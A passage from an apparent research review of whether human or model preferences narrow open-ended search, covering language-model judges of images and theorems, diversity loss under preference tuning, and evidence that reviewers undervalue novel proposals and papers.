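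The printed prompt also complicates the comparison. Earle and colleagues describe the search as having no explicit overall objective, but the prompt includes the instruction to "evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects". Picbreeder's users could pick a pleasing pattern that resembled nothing. The instruction may have raised the recognisability score, which rewards that same resemblance. It may also have reduced variety by making the models reject odd images that could have evolved into something interesting. Running the experiment without that sentence would help to separate the models' own preferences from the effect of the instruction. A run of about 10,000 images with full memory cost around $10,000, so 2,000 sessions should cost about $2,000 at most.

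One result supports using models as judges. Earle and colleagues took an image of a skull from one of the model-driven runs and changed its network's weights one at a time. The image changed fairly smoothly and mostly remained a skull, unlike the skull that Kumar and colleagues trained by gradient descent. However, Earle and colleagues found no separate control for the mouth or an eye. The networks were also grown by NEAT, which may explain the smoothness whether a person or a model chooses the images.

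### Predicting which theorems mathematicians single out

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested automatic judgement against choices that people had already made. He used Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, and recorded three ways its community singles out theorems. Contributors mark the main results of a file, curators put theorems on lists such as "100 theorems", and some theorems, such as Fermat's little theorem, appear by name in the library's notes. Any two of the three resulting groups share at most about a tenth of their combined theorems.

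One predictor used measurable features of each theorem, including the length of its statement, the length of its proof relative to the statement, the length of the chain of earlier results it depends on, and the range of subfields it draws on. A statistical model learned a weight for each feature from theorems that people had singled out. The other predictor was Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model from 2024, which rated how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem. Gangloff did not train this model on the community's choices.

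The scores below give the chance that a predictor ranks a theorem people singled out above one they didn't, within the same subfield. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Features measurable once the proof exists | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
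| Language model, given the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and language model together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

No single formula does as well as the combined features, which fits Zhang and colleagues' criticism of hand-written measures of interest. Adding information about later use to the features changed the scores by at most 0.003, so a search wouldn't have to wait years to see which theorems people use. The language model scored lower partly because it saw only the statement. When Gangloff also showed it the proof, its scores rose by 0.03 to 0.05, and it did as well as the features on main results and named theorems and better on curated lists. Adding the features still helped, so each predictor must capture part of people's judgement that the other misses.

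### How much of the taste is shared

Gangloff fitted one set of weights to all three groups and measured how much of each group's own signal the shared weights keep. With $w_0$ for the shared weights and $w_c$ for the group's own,

$$s_c = \frac{\text{score}(w_0) - 0.5}{\text{score}(w_c) - 0.5}$$

For main results, the shared weights score 0.758 and the group's own weights 0.783, so $s_c = 0.258/0.283$, or 91%. The figure is 99% for lists and 98% for named theorems. The groups single out mostly different theorems, but they share a preference for short statements with long proofs and for results that rest on a deep chain of earlier work.

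The features detected no differences in taste between subfields. Weights fitted separately to areas such as algebra and probability predicted slightly worse than weights fitted to all areas together. But individual authors showed small, stable preferences in which of their results they stated in their introductions.

Agreement within one library could just reflect what its contributors have learned to value together, so Gangloff also tried the shared weights on libraries for two other proof systems, Metamath and HOL Light. On Metamath's version of the "100 theorems" list, the shared weights scored 0.769, almost as high as weights fitted to that library (0.778). On theorems whose names don't refer to a person, they scored 0.416, worse than guessing. Most of those theorems are elementary laws, such as the commutative law, which people name because they use them constantly rather than because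 the proofs are deep. The shared weights therefore capture only some of the reasons people single out a theorem.

### From past choices to later ones

To test whether later additions could be predicted, Gangloff used Mathlib's history to reconstruct the curated lists at four earlier dates. The feature-based model, trained on those earlier lists, ranked theorems that curators added up to two and a half years later at a median of the 87th to 89th percentile. A curator who read only the top eighth of the ranking would have found about half of the later additions. The language model did better, but its training data may include much of what people later wrote about those theorems.

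Citations were harder to predict. Within a single paper, the features and the language model together scored 0.601 at identifying which results later papers would cite. The authors' own decisions about what to state in the introduction, together with whether a result was a theorem, lemma or corollary, scored 0.625. Both predictors did better on papers from November 2025 to August 2026, which appeared after the release of the language models, so neither relied on remembering the papers. (Gangloff attributes the improvement to more complete sources for the recent papers.)

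The language model's lead on curated lists seems to come from knowing the canon, meaning the results that mathematicians teach, survey and treat as landmarks. Gangloff doubts that it came from remembering famous statements, because the lead was the same on every list, including one for the undergraduate curriculum, and the model had no such lead on named theorems. Knowing the canon helps predict what curators will add next, since most additions are already part of it. It should help much less with theorems nobody has stated before, which are what an open-ended search is supposed to produce.

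An automatic explorer would also have to choose between close variants of the same theorem. Gangloff had a language model write duller versions of 1,467 theorems, such as special cases and weaker statements. With trivial variants removed, the judging model ranked the original theorem first in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for random choice. The features did better only when they included how predictable the statement was from the preceding text in the file, which already leads up to the theorem that people kept. Without that predictability measure, they picked out the original in 33% of groups that included trivial variants, compared with 21% for random choice. A search that relied on either the model or the features would probably keep many variants that a mathematician would discard.

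New definitions were even harder to judge. The features scored 0.609 at predicting which definitions contributors marked as important, and the language model scored 0.549. Later use was the best predictor, at 0.677, but a definition that a program has just invented hasn't been used yet. Gangloff suggests keeping new definitions provisionally and judging them by whether later work uses them.

The features could help people decide which of OpenAI's manuscripts to read first, but only where a formal proof exists. On ordinary papers, features of the statement alone scored 0.529 at predicting which results authors put in their introductions, while the language model scored 0.669. Even where Lean versions exist, Gangloff's weights may not suit them, because the weights come from proofs in libraries that people maintain. They favour proofs that are long for their statements, and a model may write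 a long proof because it missed a shorter one.

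## Does steering by preference narrow what gets explored?

A search that follows people's preferences may explore less than one that ignores them, for three reasons. Averaging over people discards designs that some people love and others dislike. Optimising hard for that average can make nearly all of the output match what only a slight majority prefers. And a site that mostly shows what is already popular limits what its users can pick next, even if it never averages their preferences or changes the generator.

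Lehman and Miikkulainen counted favourites instead of averaging ratings, which kept images that divided their raters. Counting favourites doesn't help an image that no rater sees, so that problem needs a different fix.

### How a 60% preference becomes 98% of the output

When engineers tune a generator on a preference model's scores, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the original generator. Write $p_0(x)$ for the probability that the original generator produces $x$, $p(x)$ for the tuned generator's probability and $r(x)$ for the score. Tuning then maximises

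$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}\right]$$

The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two generators behave identically and grows as they drift apart, and $\beta$ sets how much that drift costs. At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one output to another gains nothing, so $r(x) - \beta \ln\big(p(x)/p_0(x)\big)$ must be the same for every output. Solving for $p$ gives

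$$p(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Suppose the original generator draws style A half of the time and style B the other half, and 60% of raters prefer A. The Bradley-Terry formula puts A's score ahead by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$. With $\beta = 0.1$,

$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = \frac{0.5}{0.5}\times e^{0.405/0.1} \approx 58$$

so A ends up at about 98% of the output. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that engineers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1 for language models. The table gives A's final share for several values.

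| $\beta$ | 60% of raters prefer A | 80% of raters prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | practically 100% | practically 100% |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that under this penalty, anything the original generator can produce keeps some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. That is technically correct, but B would be too rare to be useful in a search, because users can only branch from an odd image if they notice it. A screen of 15 images would now include B about 23% of the time in the 60% case. In the 80% case, a user would have to look through about a million images to find one.

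Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts. The table fits the second explanation better, since a stronger penalty leaves more room for B. A narrower criticism of the penalty still makes sense. A single number, $\beta$, controls both how varied the output is and how closely it follows the original generator, so engineers can't adjust one without the other.

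The clicks also don't show why 40% of raters chose B. Perhaps two-fifths of people always prefer it, and tuning removes the option they like. Perhaps nearly everyone is indifferent, as with two synonyms, and tuning removes only harmless variety. If the clicks for B were mostly mistakes, amplifying the majority's choice is useful because it corrects them, as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues used a dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they think much of that disagreement was noise.

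The formula describes training run to convergence, but real training often stops earlier, so the amount of variety real models lose has to be measured.

### Are language models' answers too alike?

Researchers usually measure how varied a set of texts is with an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, or list of numbers. Two texts have a similarity of 1 if their vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

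In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They tested over 70 models and report 25 in detail. In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers to that request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and some pairs of models shared whole phrases. The study doesn't compare models before and after preference training. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause of the similarity open, but suggest shared training data and contamination from AI-written text as possibilities.

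These similarities are less striking against a better baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original study compared them only with similarities between answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a format even when their ideas differ. The paper found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than the original comparison suggested.

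One idea is clearly the most common, though. In 750 answers from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river, as did 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original study's models. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so only human answers to the same request could show whether the models are narrower than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers but discarded them, suspecting that language models had written most of them.

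*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers with people's, using OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. It covers 390 requests in 13 languages, most with at least three human answers, and collects 50 answers to each from 23 models. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people. The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, a gap of 0.093. The models' answers were about four times as long as people's, but cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the gap between one model and several people.

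People's answers are generally more varied than models' answers, but in Basque they were more alike than those of different models. Davey and colleagues also found that some small models looked varied in Basque and Japanese only because they produced gibberish, so a high variety score doesn't always mean more ideas.

### How much of this comes from preference training?

To find out when a model's answers become less varied, researchers need copies of the model from each stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers published such copies. They gave each copy 15 kinds of task, from summaries to stories, and measured the average distance between 16 answers to the same request.

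Two lines of the family, Think and Instruct, went through the same three training stages with different data. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. The second trains it on pairs of answers, one marked as better, and the third rewards it mostly for answers that a program can check. The Think line learned to reason step by step from examples written by only two models, while the Instruct line used a wider range of sources. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's variety.

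| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Training on preferred answers | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left at the end | 38 | 34 |

Most of the loss therefore happened before preference training. Versions that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety, so further training doesn't have to narrow a model much. Preference training still had a clear effect on the Instruct line, which had more variety left to lose. That line's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model and regained some variety, so the two columns aren't independent experiments. A GPT model, not a person, judged some of the Instruct line's pairs, so these results are an uncertain guide to the effect of human preferences.

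Part of the drop in variety was an improvement, because the trained models made fewer mistakes. On beginner programming tasks, only 38% of the drop remained when Karouzos and colleagues compared correct answers alone. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% remained. In creative writing, the variety score fell from 0.54 to about 0.20, although a language model preferred the trained models' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time. A trained model is the better choice for a reader who wants one story, but it may not be for a search that needs fifty different stories to build on.

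*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which preference training reduced variety compared with the original model. The finding that preference training reduces variety is well supported, but Karouzos and colleagues' evidence suggests that preferences are only one cause of the reduction and often not the largest.

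### One look and one standard of beauty

For image generators, researchers have mostly tested whether users can still get an unconventional picture when they ask for one. In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite 300 ordinary captions to include requests for effects that raters usually mark down, such as bad lighting, clashing colours or gloomy moods. They then compared tuned generators with the same generators before tuning.

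DanceFlux, tuned partly on the Human Preference Score, did especially badly. About 64% of the time, its picture for the rewritten caption showed the requested effects no better than its picture for the ordinary one. It could draw happy faces but often failed at angry, fearful and sad ones. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 tuned on PickScore drew more conventionally attractive pictures than the original, but it wasn't significantly worse at producing the requested effects (p = 0.57). So tuning on preferences doesn't always stop a model from producing unusual pictures.

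The preference models differed just as much. Guo and colleagues tested which of two pictures each model rated as the better match for a rewritten caption. CLIP agreed with the reference answer 91% of the time, PickScore 85% and HPSv3 only 38%. A larger language model supplied the reference answers, and its judgements agreed well with people's. HPSv3's developers had discarded pairs on which their annotators disagreed. Poor comprehension probably doesn't explain its low score, since the older, untuned CLIP did better.

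Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, traced one such preference, for attractive faces, from raters to generators. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, presented as all AI-generated, though half were real photographs of celebrities. When two photographs were both real, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when told to judge only image quality, though the bias was weaker then than when they ranked by aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their rankings.

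In a simulated leaderboard based on these choices, attractive AI-generated faces finished about 124 points ahead of less attractive real ones, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. If a generator started with equal shares of the two and was tuned on that preference with $\beta = 0.1$, the formula predicts that it would produce about 1,260 attractive faces for every less attractive one. No one has run that exact experiment, but Mannering and colleagues did tune two generators on preference models. As tuning went on, the faces became noticeably younger and more female, and a separate program rated them as more attractive.

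They also steered a generator without changing it, by searching for starting noise that HPSv2.1 would score highly. This is the kind of search inside a trained model described earlier, with a preference score in place of a person. For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the average predicted attractiveness of one generator's images rose from 0.15 before the search to 0.87 after 20 steps, on a scale from 0 to 1. The search steered away from what the prompt asked for, even though the generator could draw it.

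### Popularity, and the people who keep things varied

Showing people what is already popular can narrow a search without any tuning. Suppose two pictures are equally good, and 5% of the people who see either one branch from it. If 1,000 people see the first on the front page and 100 find the second on their own, the first gets 50 branches and the second gets 5. A page that ranks pictures by branches would then keep the first on top, and the gap would look like a difference in quality. Picbreeder's branching figures can't separate the effect of exposure from that of quality. A clean test would randomly assign users to different front pages, and none of the studies here did that.

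The best data on attention are evidence against narrowing. They come from Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents post, each configured by a human user. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, collected 13.5 million posts and comments from January to June 2026 and studied 30,076 regularly active agents. Agents whose writing differed more from other agents' writing tended to get replies more often, relative to what was usual for their community that week (correlation 0.33). But these were agents replying to agents, and people browsing a gallery may behave differently.

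Overall, the range of posts on the network narrowed. Lai and colleagues measured the average distance between an agent's own posts within a week. On this measure, two unrelated posts by different people are about 0.89 apart. The average was 0.49 for agents and 0.79 for comparable Reddit users. Over an agent's first four weeks, it fell by about 0.013 a week, while Reddit users showed no such decline. Agents also became slightly more like each other.

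About 13% of agents ranked in the top fifth both for varied output and for difference from other agents. To find out what their users did, Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 users and surveyed 53:

- Users whose agents stayed varied cared more about novelty. In the survey, 69% of users with more varied agents chose originality as one of three main criteria for judging their agent, compared with 39% of users with less varied ones (p = 0.046). Users could choose from nine criteria, so a difference this large could easily be luck.
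- They gave their agents a wide range of material. One user fed his agent books and long conversations instead of a task, which he described as giving it "a library card". Another had started his agent on food affordability and broadened it to finance when its replies became repetitive.
- They didn't intervene more often. Among users who had changed their setup, 39% of those with more varied agents had most recently changed the model settings, tools or information sources, compared with 6% of the others.

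Users of less varied agents noticed the repetition too, but minded it less. One said he didn't much care what his agent wrote as long as it earned points on the site. In communities with a larger share of novel agents, everyone else's posts were also more varied, but only by about 1% over the usual range.

The study can't show that the users caused the novelty. Lai and colleagues chose interviewees by how novel their agents already were, all the interviewees were men, and the survey covered only agents that already stood out from their peers. The agents also ran on different language models, and users may have written some posts themselves. If the users did cause the novelty, they did so mostly by supplying new material, which they couldn't have done just by picking favourites from what the generator offered.

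Other studies give human choice a more direct role. Lai and colleagues describe an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues with 879 people, in which AI-only networks started out creative but became less varied, while mixed networks of people and AI stayed varied. They also describe a study of an art platform by Zhou and colleagues, in which the creators who benefited from AI were those who actively explored and filtered its output. Picbreeder's human-chosen collection was also more varied than one grown by random choices. In all three cases, many people made separate choices, and there was no averaged score to optimise.

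### Testing the remedies

One remedy is to fit the output to each person's taste, as Midjourney's profiles do. Flux Krea, an image generator tuned to one team's taste instead of a general standard, provides the closest evidence on whether this keeps the range of outputs wide. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it followed unconventional captions better than the other Flux models. But its developers also started from a rawer version of the model, which may explain the result instead.

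Personal models preserve variety between people, but they might still narrow what each person sees. Someone who picks A over B 80% of the time apparently enjoys B now and then, yet a personal model tuned with $\beta = 0.1$ would show them B only once in a million pictures.

Another remedy is to treat difference as a goal in its own right. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty in two, so that one number, $\alpha$, controls variety and $\beta$ controls closeness to the original model:

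$$p(x) \propto p_0(x)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(x)/\alpha}$$

In the two-style example with $\beta = 0.1$, setting $\alpha$ to 0.2 reduces A's share from 98% to 88%, and setting it to 1 reduces it to 60%, exactly the share of raters who prefer A. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter language model, the ordinarily tuned version kept naming the doctor Amelia when asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, while the version tuned with the new method gave more varied names and families. The new method also damaged the text less than the usual approach of making the model choose its words more randomly. Quality fell when $\alpha$ was too high, so the recommended value is between the two extremes.

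*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* describes two related methods, one that favours varied answers among the preferred ones and another that treats near-equal answers as ties. Both work on one request or one pair at a time. A quality diversity algorithm goes further by storing A and B in separate cells, so the 60% preference never makes them compete. Ding and colleagues' search by similarity judgements produced sets of pictures that people found more varied, although it also ran inside a fixed generator.

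Mannering and colleagues tried correcting the scores instead. They adjust each face's score according to its predicted attractiveness, which in one case cut the correlation between the two from 0.33 to 0.09. They tested only the scores, not whether a generator tuned on the corrected scores would draw more varied faces. The method also works only on biases that someone has already identified.

Users can also ask for something unusual. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, which nearly tripled the number of dimensions along which the answers differed (from 44 to 120). The number of distinct ideas per topic rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which wasn't statistically significant, so much of the gain may be in wording. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that prompts and settings alone can't restore the variety lost in training, but they mainly tested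 switching off the models' step-by-step reasoning, not asking for originality.

### The Cultural Alien Sampler

A final approach changes which ideas enter the search. In *Cultural Alien Sampler*, Artiles, Yakura and colleagues (2025) built a program that looks for combinations of concepts that fit together but that artists rarely use. They assigned concepts such as "rabbit" or "machinery" to the paintings in the WikiArt collection and trained two small language models on these concepts. One learned which concepts appear together in a painting, and the other learned which appear together across an artist's work.

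For each new idea, the program draws $N = 256$ candidate combinations from the first model and ranks them twice, with rank 1 for the most likely. With $R_1$ for the rank as a painting and $R_2$ for the rank as part of one artist's repertoire, the score is

$$S = (1-w)(N - R_1) - w\,(N - R_2), \qquad w = 0.85$$

In an invented example with three candidates, a familiar one that ranks 1st for coherence and 10th for familiarity scores −171. A coherent but unusual one that ranks 20th and 200th scores −12. The highest score, −4, goes to a candidate that ranks 250th on both, although it is among the least coherent. At this setting the score mostly rewards being unusual, and the results stay coherent mainly because all the candidates came from the model of real paintings.

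GPT-4o turned the chosen concepts into prompts for an image generator, and the sampler dropped concepts that stopped producing novel results. Artiles and colleagues compared the sampler's choices with concepts chosen by GPT-4o, by art students and at random. Fifty people compared the images for originality and another fifty compared them for harmony. For originality, the sampler scored 0.050 on the Bradley-Terry scale and GPT-4o scored 0.018. At that difference, which wasn't significant, people would judge the sampler's image more original than GPT-4o's about 51% of the time. For harmony, the sampler significantly beat GPT-4o and did about as well as the students.

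The sampler's advantage was clearer in 200-generation runs from five starting points. When GPT-4o could choose any concept, it returned close to earlier ideas in 95% of generations and reached nearly its full range by generation 25. The sampler returned close to earlier ideas in 45% of generations and kept widening its range until about generation 100, compared with 48% and about generation 130 for random choice. The sampler therefore explored only slightly more than random choice did, but its pictures were more coherent, which is what it was designed for.

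### What a long run might do

No study has yet compared a long open-ended search steered by human preferences with the same search steered another way. Artiles and colleagues' 200-generation runs had no human judges. Moltbook's users steered their agents for months, but nobody assigned them a steering method. Picbreeder ran for years, but there was no matched site that averaged users' votes to compare it with. The tuning studies sample from a generator without building an archive.

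Some effects, such as that of repeated tuning, would appear only in a long run. If the makers of the two-style generator tuned it again, starting from the tuned version, with the same 60% preference and $\beta = 0.1$, A's share would rise from 98.3% to 99.97%. Raters in the second round would see B in only about one picture in 59, so they would have few chances to say they liked it. An archive like Picbreeder's would keep B available to anyone who wanted to branch from it, but no one has measured whether enough people would.

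## Do people undervalue things unlike anything they have seen?

An archive keeps an unusual artifact available, but the search won't build on it unless someone recognises its worth. People might rate unfamiliar things too low because they dislike novelty, or because they can't tell how good a new thing is and rate it cautiously. More information should help a cautious judge, but it may not change the ratings of one who dislikes novelty.

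### How caution can pass over the better artifact

Suppose the quality $q$ of artifacts follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A judge sees only an impression $x$, which is the quality plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. The judge's best estimate of the quality is

$$v = \frac{x}{1+\sigma^2}$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls the impression towards the mean. Suppose the error has variance 0.25 for a familiar kind of artifact, which gives the impression a weight of 0.8, and variance 4 for something unlike anything the judge has seen, which gives it a weight of 0.2. The judge then values a novel artifact of quality 2 at 0.4 on average, and a familiar one of quality 1 at 0.8. The judge rates the better artifact lower, despite having no dislike of novelty and making the best use of the evidence.

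The last column of the table describes a judge who is just as cautious but also takes 0.5 off anything novel out of dislike.

| True quality | Familiar | Novel, cautious judge | Novel, judge who also dislikes novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| −1 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| −2 | −1.6 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

Caution makes good novel artifacts look worse than they are and bad ones look better, so the average over all novel artifacts stays at 0, whereas dislike lowers it. More evidence reduces the effect of caution but not of dislike. After $n$ independent impressions, the right weight on their average is $n/(n+\sigma^2)$. Three impressions of the novel artifact give a weight of 3/7, or 0.43, and a value of 0.86, which is above the familiar artifact's 0.8. The judge who dislikes novelty would still subtract 0.5 after a hundred impressions.

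A judge may also expect new things to be worse on average, which lowers their scores just as dislike would. If new things are worse on average, this expectation is correct.

### Uncertainty and the word "creative"

*The Bias Against Creativity* (Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo, 2010) reports two experiments on whether feeling uncertain turns people against creative ideas. In the first, 73 people took an implicit association test, which compares how quickly they sort words when "creative" words share a key with pleasant words and when they share one with unpleasant words such as "vomit". To make 28 of them feel uncertain, the experimenters told them before the test that a random lottery might pay them extra money. On a scale where positive scores mean a bias against creativity relative to practicality, this group averaged 0.15 and the others −0.23 (p = 0.001). When asked directly, the two groups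 gave creativity similar ratings.

The participants were uncertain about money, which did not reduce what they knew about any idea. The shift in their associations therefore cannot be the kind of caution in the model, which comes from having less information. It looks more like a mood that makes novelty less appealing, although the experiment measured only associations with words.

In the second experiment, the researchers had 140 students write an essay arguing either that every problem has only one correct solution or that every problem has more than one. The students then rated the creativity of a running shoe that uses nanotechnology to adjust the thickness of its fabric and cool the foot. On a scale from 1 to 7, the ratings averaged 5.06 among those who had argued for one solution and 5.76 among the others. That gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is a fairly large effect for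 writing a short essay.

The students rated how creative the shoe was, not whether they wanted it or would fund it, so the result does not show that people reject creative ideas. They also rated only one idea, so the essay may have made them harsher about ideas in general. The bias in associations explains little of the gap, because accounting for it reduced the essay's estimated effect only from 0.64 to 0.56 points.

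### What reviewers did with novel grant proposals

Research funding is a closer parallel to a search, because reviewers decide which ideas others can develop. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran part of a real grant competition on endocrine disease at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored them from 1 to 10 for likely impact, producing 2,130 scores. The researchers and applicants did not know each other's identities.

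To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers ranked the proposals by the share of their keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of some 21 million articles. The most novel proposal's expected score was 2.67 points lower than the least novel's, a little more than one standard deviation of all scores. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the study, estimated the penalty at 4.5 percentiles for each standard deviation of novelty, or about seven places in a field of 150. Reviewers' doubts about feasibility explained less than half of the penalty.

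The size of the penalty depends heavily on the statistical model. The 2.67 figure comes from comparing proposals with similar topics, lengths, references and authors. Without those adjustments, the drop is 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, so it could easily be zero. Boudreau and colleagues argue that their adjustments leave little room for hidden differences in quality, because they explain almost as much of the variation as a separate term for each proposal would. But the adjusted figure uses only 689 scores, or roughly 50 proposals at about 14 reviewers each. With so few proposals, a long list of adjustments, including one for each keyword, could explain most of the differences between them even if it didn't capture their quality.

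They also argue against the idea that reviewers were merely unsure, because reviewers' scores were no more scattered for novel proposals than for others. This is a good argument against reviewers who report their raw impressions, but not against cautious ones. If many cautious judges rate the same artifact, the variance of their ratings is the squared weight times the error variance:

$$0.8^2 \times 0.25 = 0.16, \qquad 0.2^2 \times 4 = 0.16$$

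In the worked example, then, judges disagree equally about familiar and novel artifacts. Caution should, however, bring the scores of different novel proposals closer together, and that didn't happen. Caution also can't explain a lower average. If the penalty is real, the reviewers either disliked novelty, misread it or expected novel proposals to do worse. Boudreau and colleagues favour misreading, because they think experts apply what they know about old problems to new ones where it no longer fits. They accept that highly novel proposals may really be worse on average.

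### Novel papers and late recognition

Grant reviewers score work before anyone has done it, so nobody learns what became of the ideas they turned down. Published papers leave a longer record. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed 661,643 articles from 2001 for 15 years. They looked at which journals each article cited and counted the pairs of journals that no earlier article since 1980 had cited together, giving more weight to pairs from distant subjects:

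$$\text{Novelty} = \sum_{\text{new pairs}} (1-\cos_{ij})$$

Here $\cos_{ij}$ is close to 1 when journals $i$ and $j$ usually appear alongside the same other journals. One article in the study showed how valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts on an enzyme that helps switch genes off. It cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs, and nine of those pairs were new. It scored in the most novel 1% of its field and prompted many studies of the drug as a cancer treatment.

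Most articles (89%) made no new pair at all. Wang and colleagues call the top 1% in each field highly novel and compare them with articles that made no new pair but were similar in field, number of references and number of authors:

| Outcome for highly novel articles | Compared with articles with no new pair |
|---|---|
| Among the 1% most cited after 15 years | odds 57% higher |
| Among the 10% least cited after 15 years | odds 15% higher (against the middle 80%) |
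| Among the 1% most cited by other fields | odds 95% higher |
| Among the 1% most cited by their own field | no significant difference |
| Impact factor of the journal that published them | 17% lower |

If 10 in every 1,000 ordinary articles reach the most-cited 1%, about 16 in every 1,000 comparable highly novel ones do. The large majority of highly novel articles don't become hits, so a reviewer who doubts that one will is usually right.

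Over the first one or two years, highly novel articles were less likely than others to be among the most cited. From the fourth year they were more likely to be, and their lead kept growing. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to get ahead. This delay is consistent with scientists judging unfamiliar work cautiously until they had seen more of it, but they may also have needed that long to build on the work, even if they saw its value at once.

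The lower impact factor is the most direct evidence that gatekeepers penalize novelty, but it appears only after Wang and colleagues adjust for differences such as field. Before adjustment, novel articles appeared on average in journals with higher impact factors. Researchers with unusual work may also choose less prominent journals themselves. The measure of novelty probably also makes novel work look slightly better than it is, because a new pair counts only if a later article reused it within three years.

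The wider range of outcomes conflicts with the model's assumption that novel and familiar artifacts vary equally in quality. If the quality of novel artifacts has variance $\tau^2$, the right weight is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$. With $\tau^2 = 4$ and the error variance $\sigma^2$ still 4, the weight rises to 0.5, and the judge values the novel artifact of quality 2 at 1.0, more than the familiar one. A judge who underestimates how much new things vary will therefore be too cautious. The measured difference is much smaller than the fourfold one in this example, though. Wang and colleagues estimate that citations of highly novel articles are about 18% more dispersed.

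### Berlyne's curve

In the early 1970s the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that liking rises with novelty up to a point and then falls. He explained this with two responses. A pleasant one begins at low levels of novelty and then levels off, while an unpleasant one needs more novelty to begin but eventually outweighs it. With $S(n) = 1/(1+e^{-n})$, an S-shaped curve, and invented constants, liking at novelty $n$ could be

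$$L(n) = S(n-2) - 1.5\,S(n-5)$$

This gives 0.11 at $n=0$, 0.55 at $n=3$ and −0.11 at $n=6$. Repeated exposure makes a thing less novel, moving it left on the curve. Exposure can turn something people dislike at $n=6$ into a favourite at $n=3$, and more exposure can then make it dull at $n=0$. A single rating therefore depends partly on when a person gives it.

The grant scores roughly follow this pattern. They rose with small amounts of novelty, and the overall penalty came mostly from the most novel fifth of proposals.

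Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an Ideal Quote?*, show more clearly that preference can rise with novelty. They built a program that recommends quotations for a passage and favours ones that are hard for a language model to predict from that passage. They gave 100 people short passages, each with two suitable quotations, one from their program and one from an earlier system that looks mainly for a good match. People chose the more novel quotation 78% of the time and the other 17% when asked which they would use as the author. In a second task with three options, they chose an unexpected but fitting quotation 67% of the time, a cliché 18% and a surprising one that didn't quite fit 15%.

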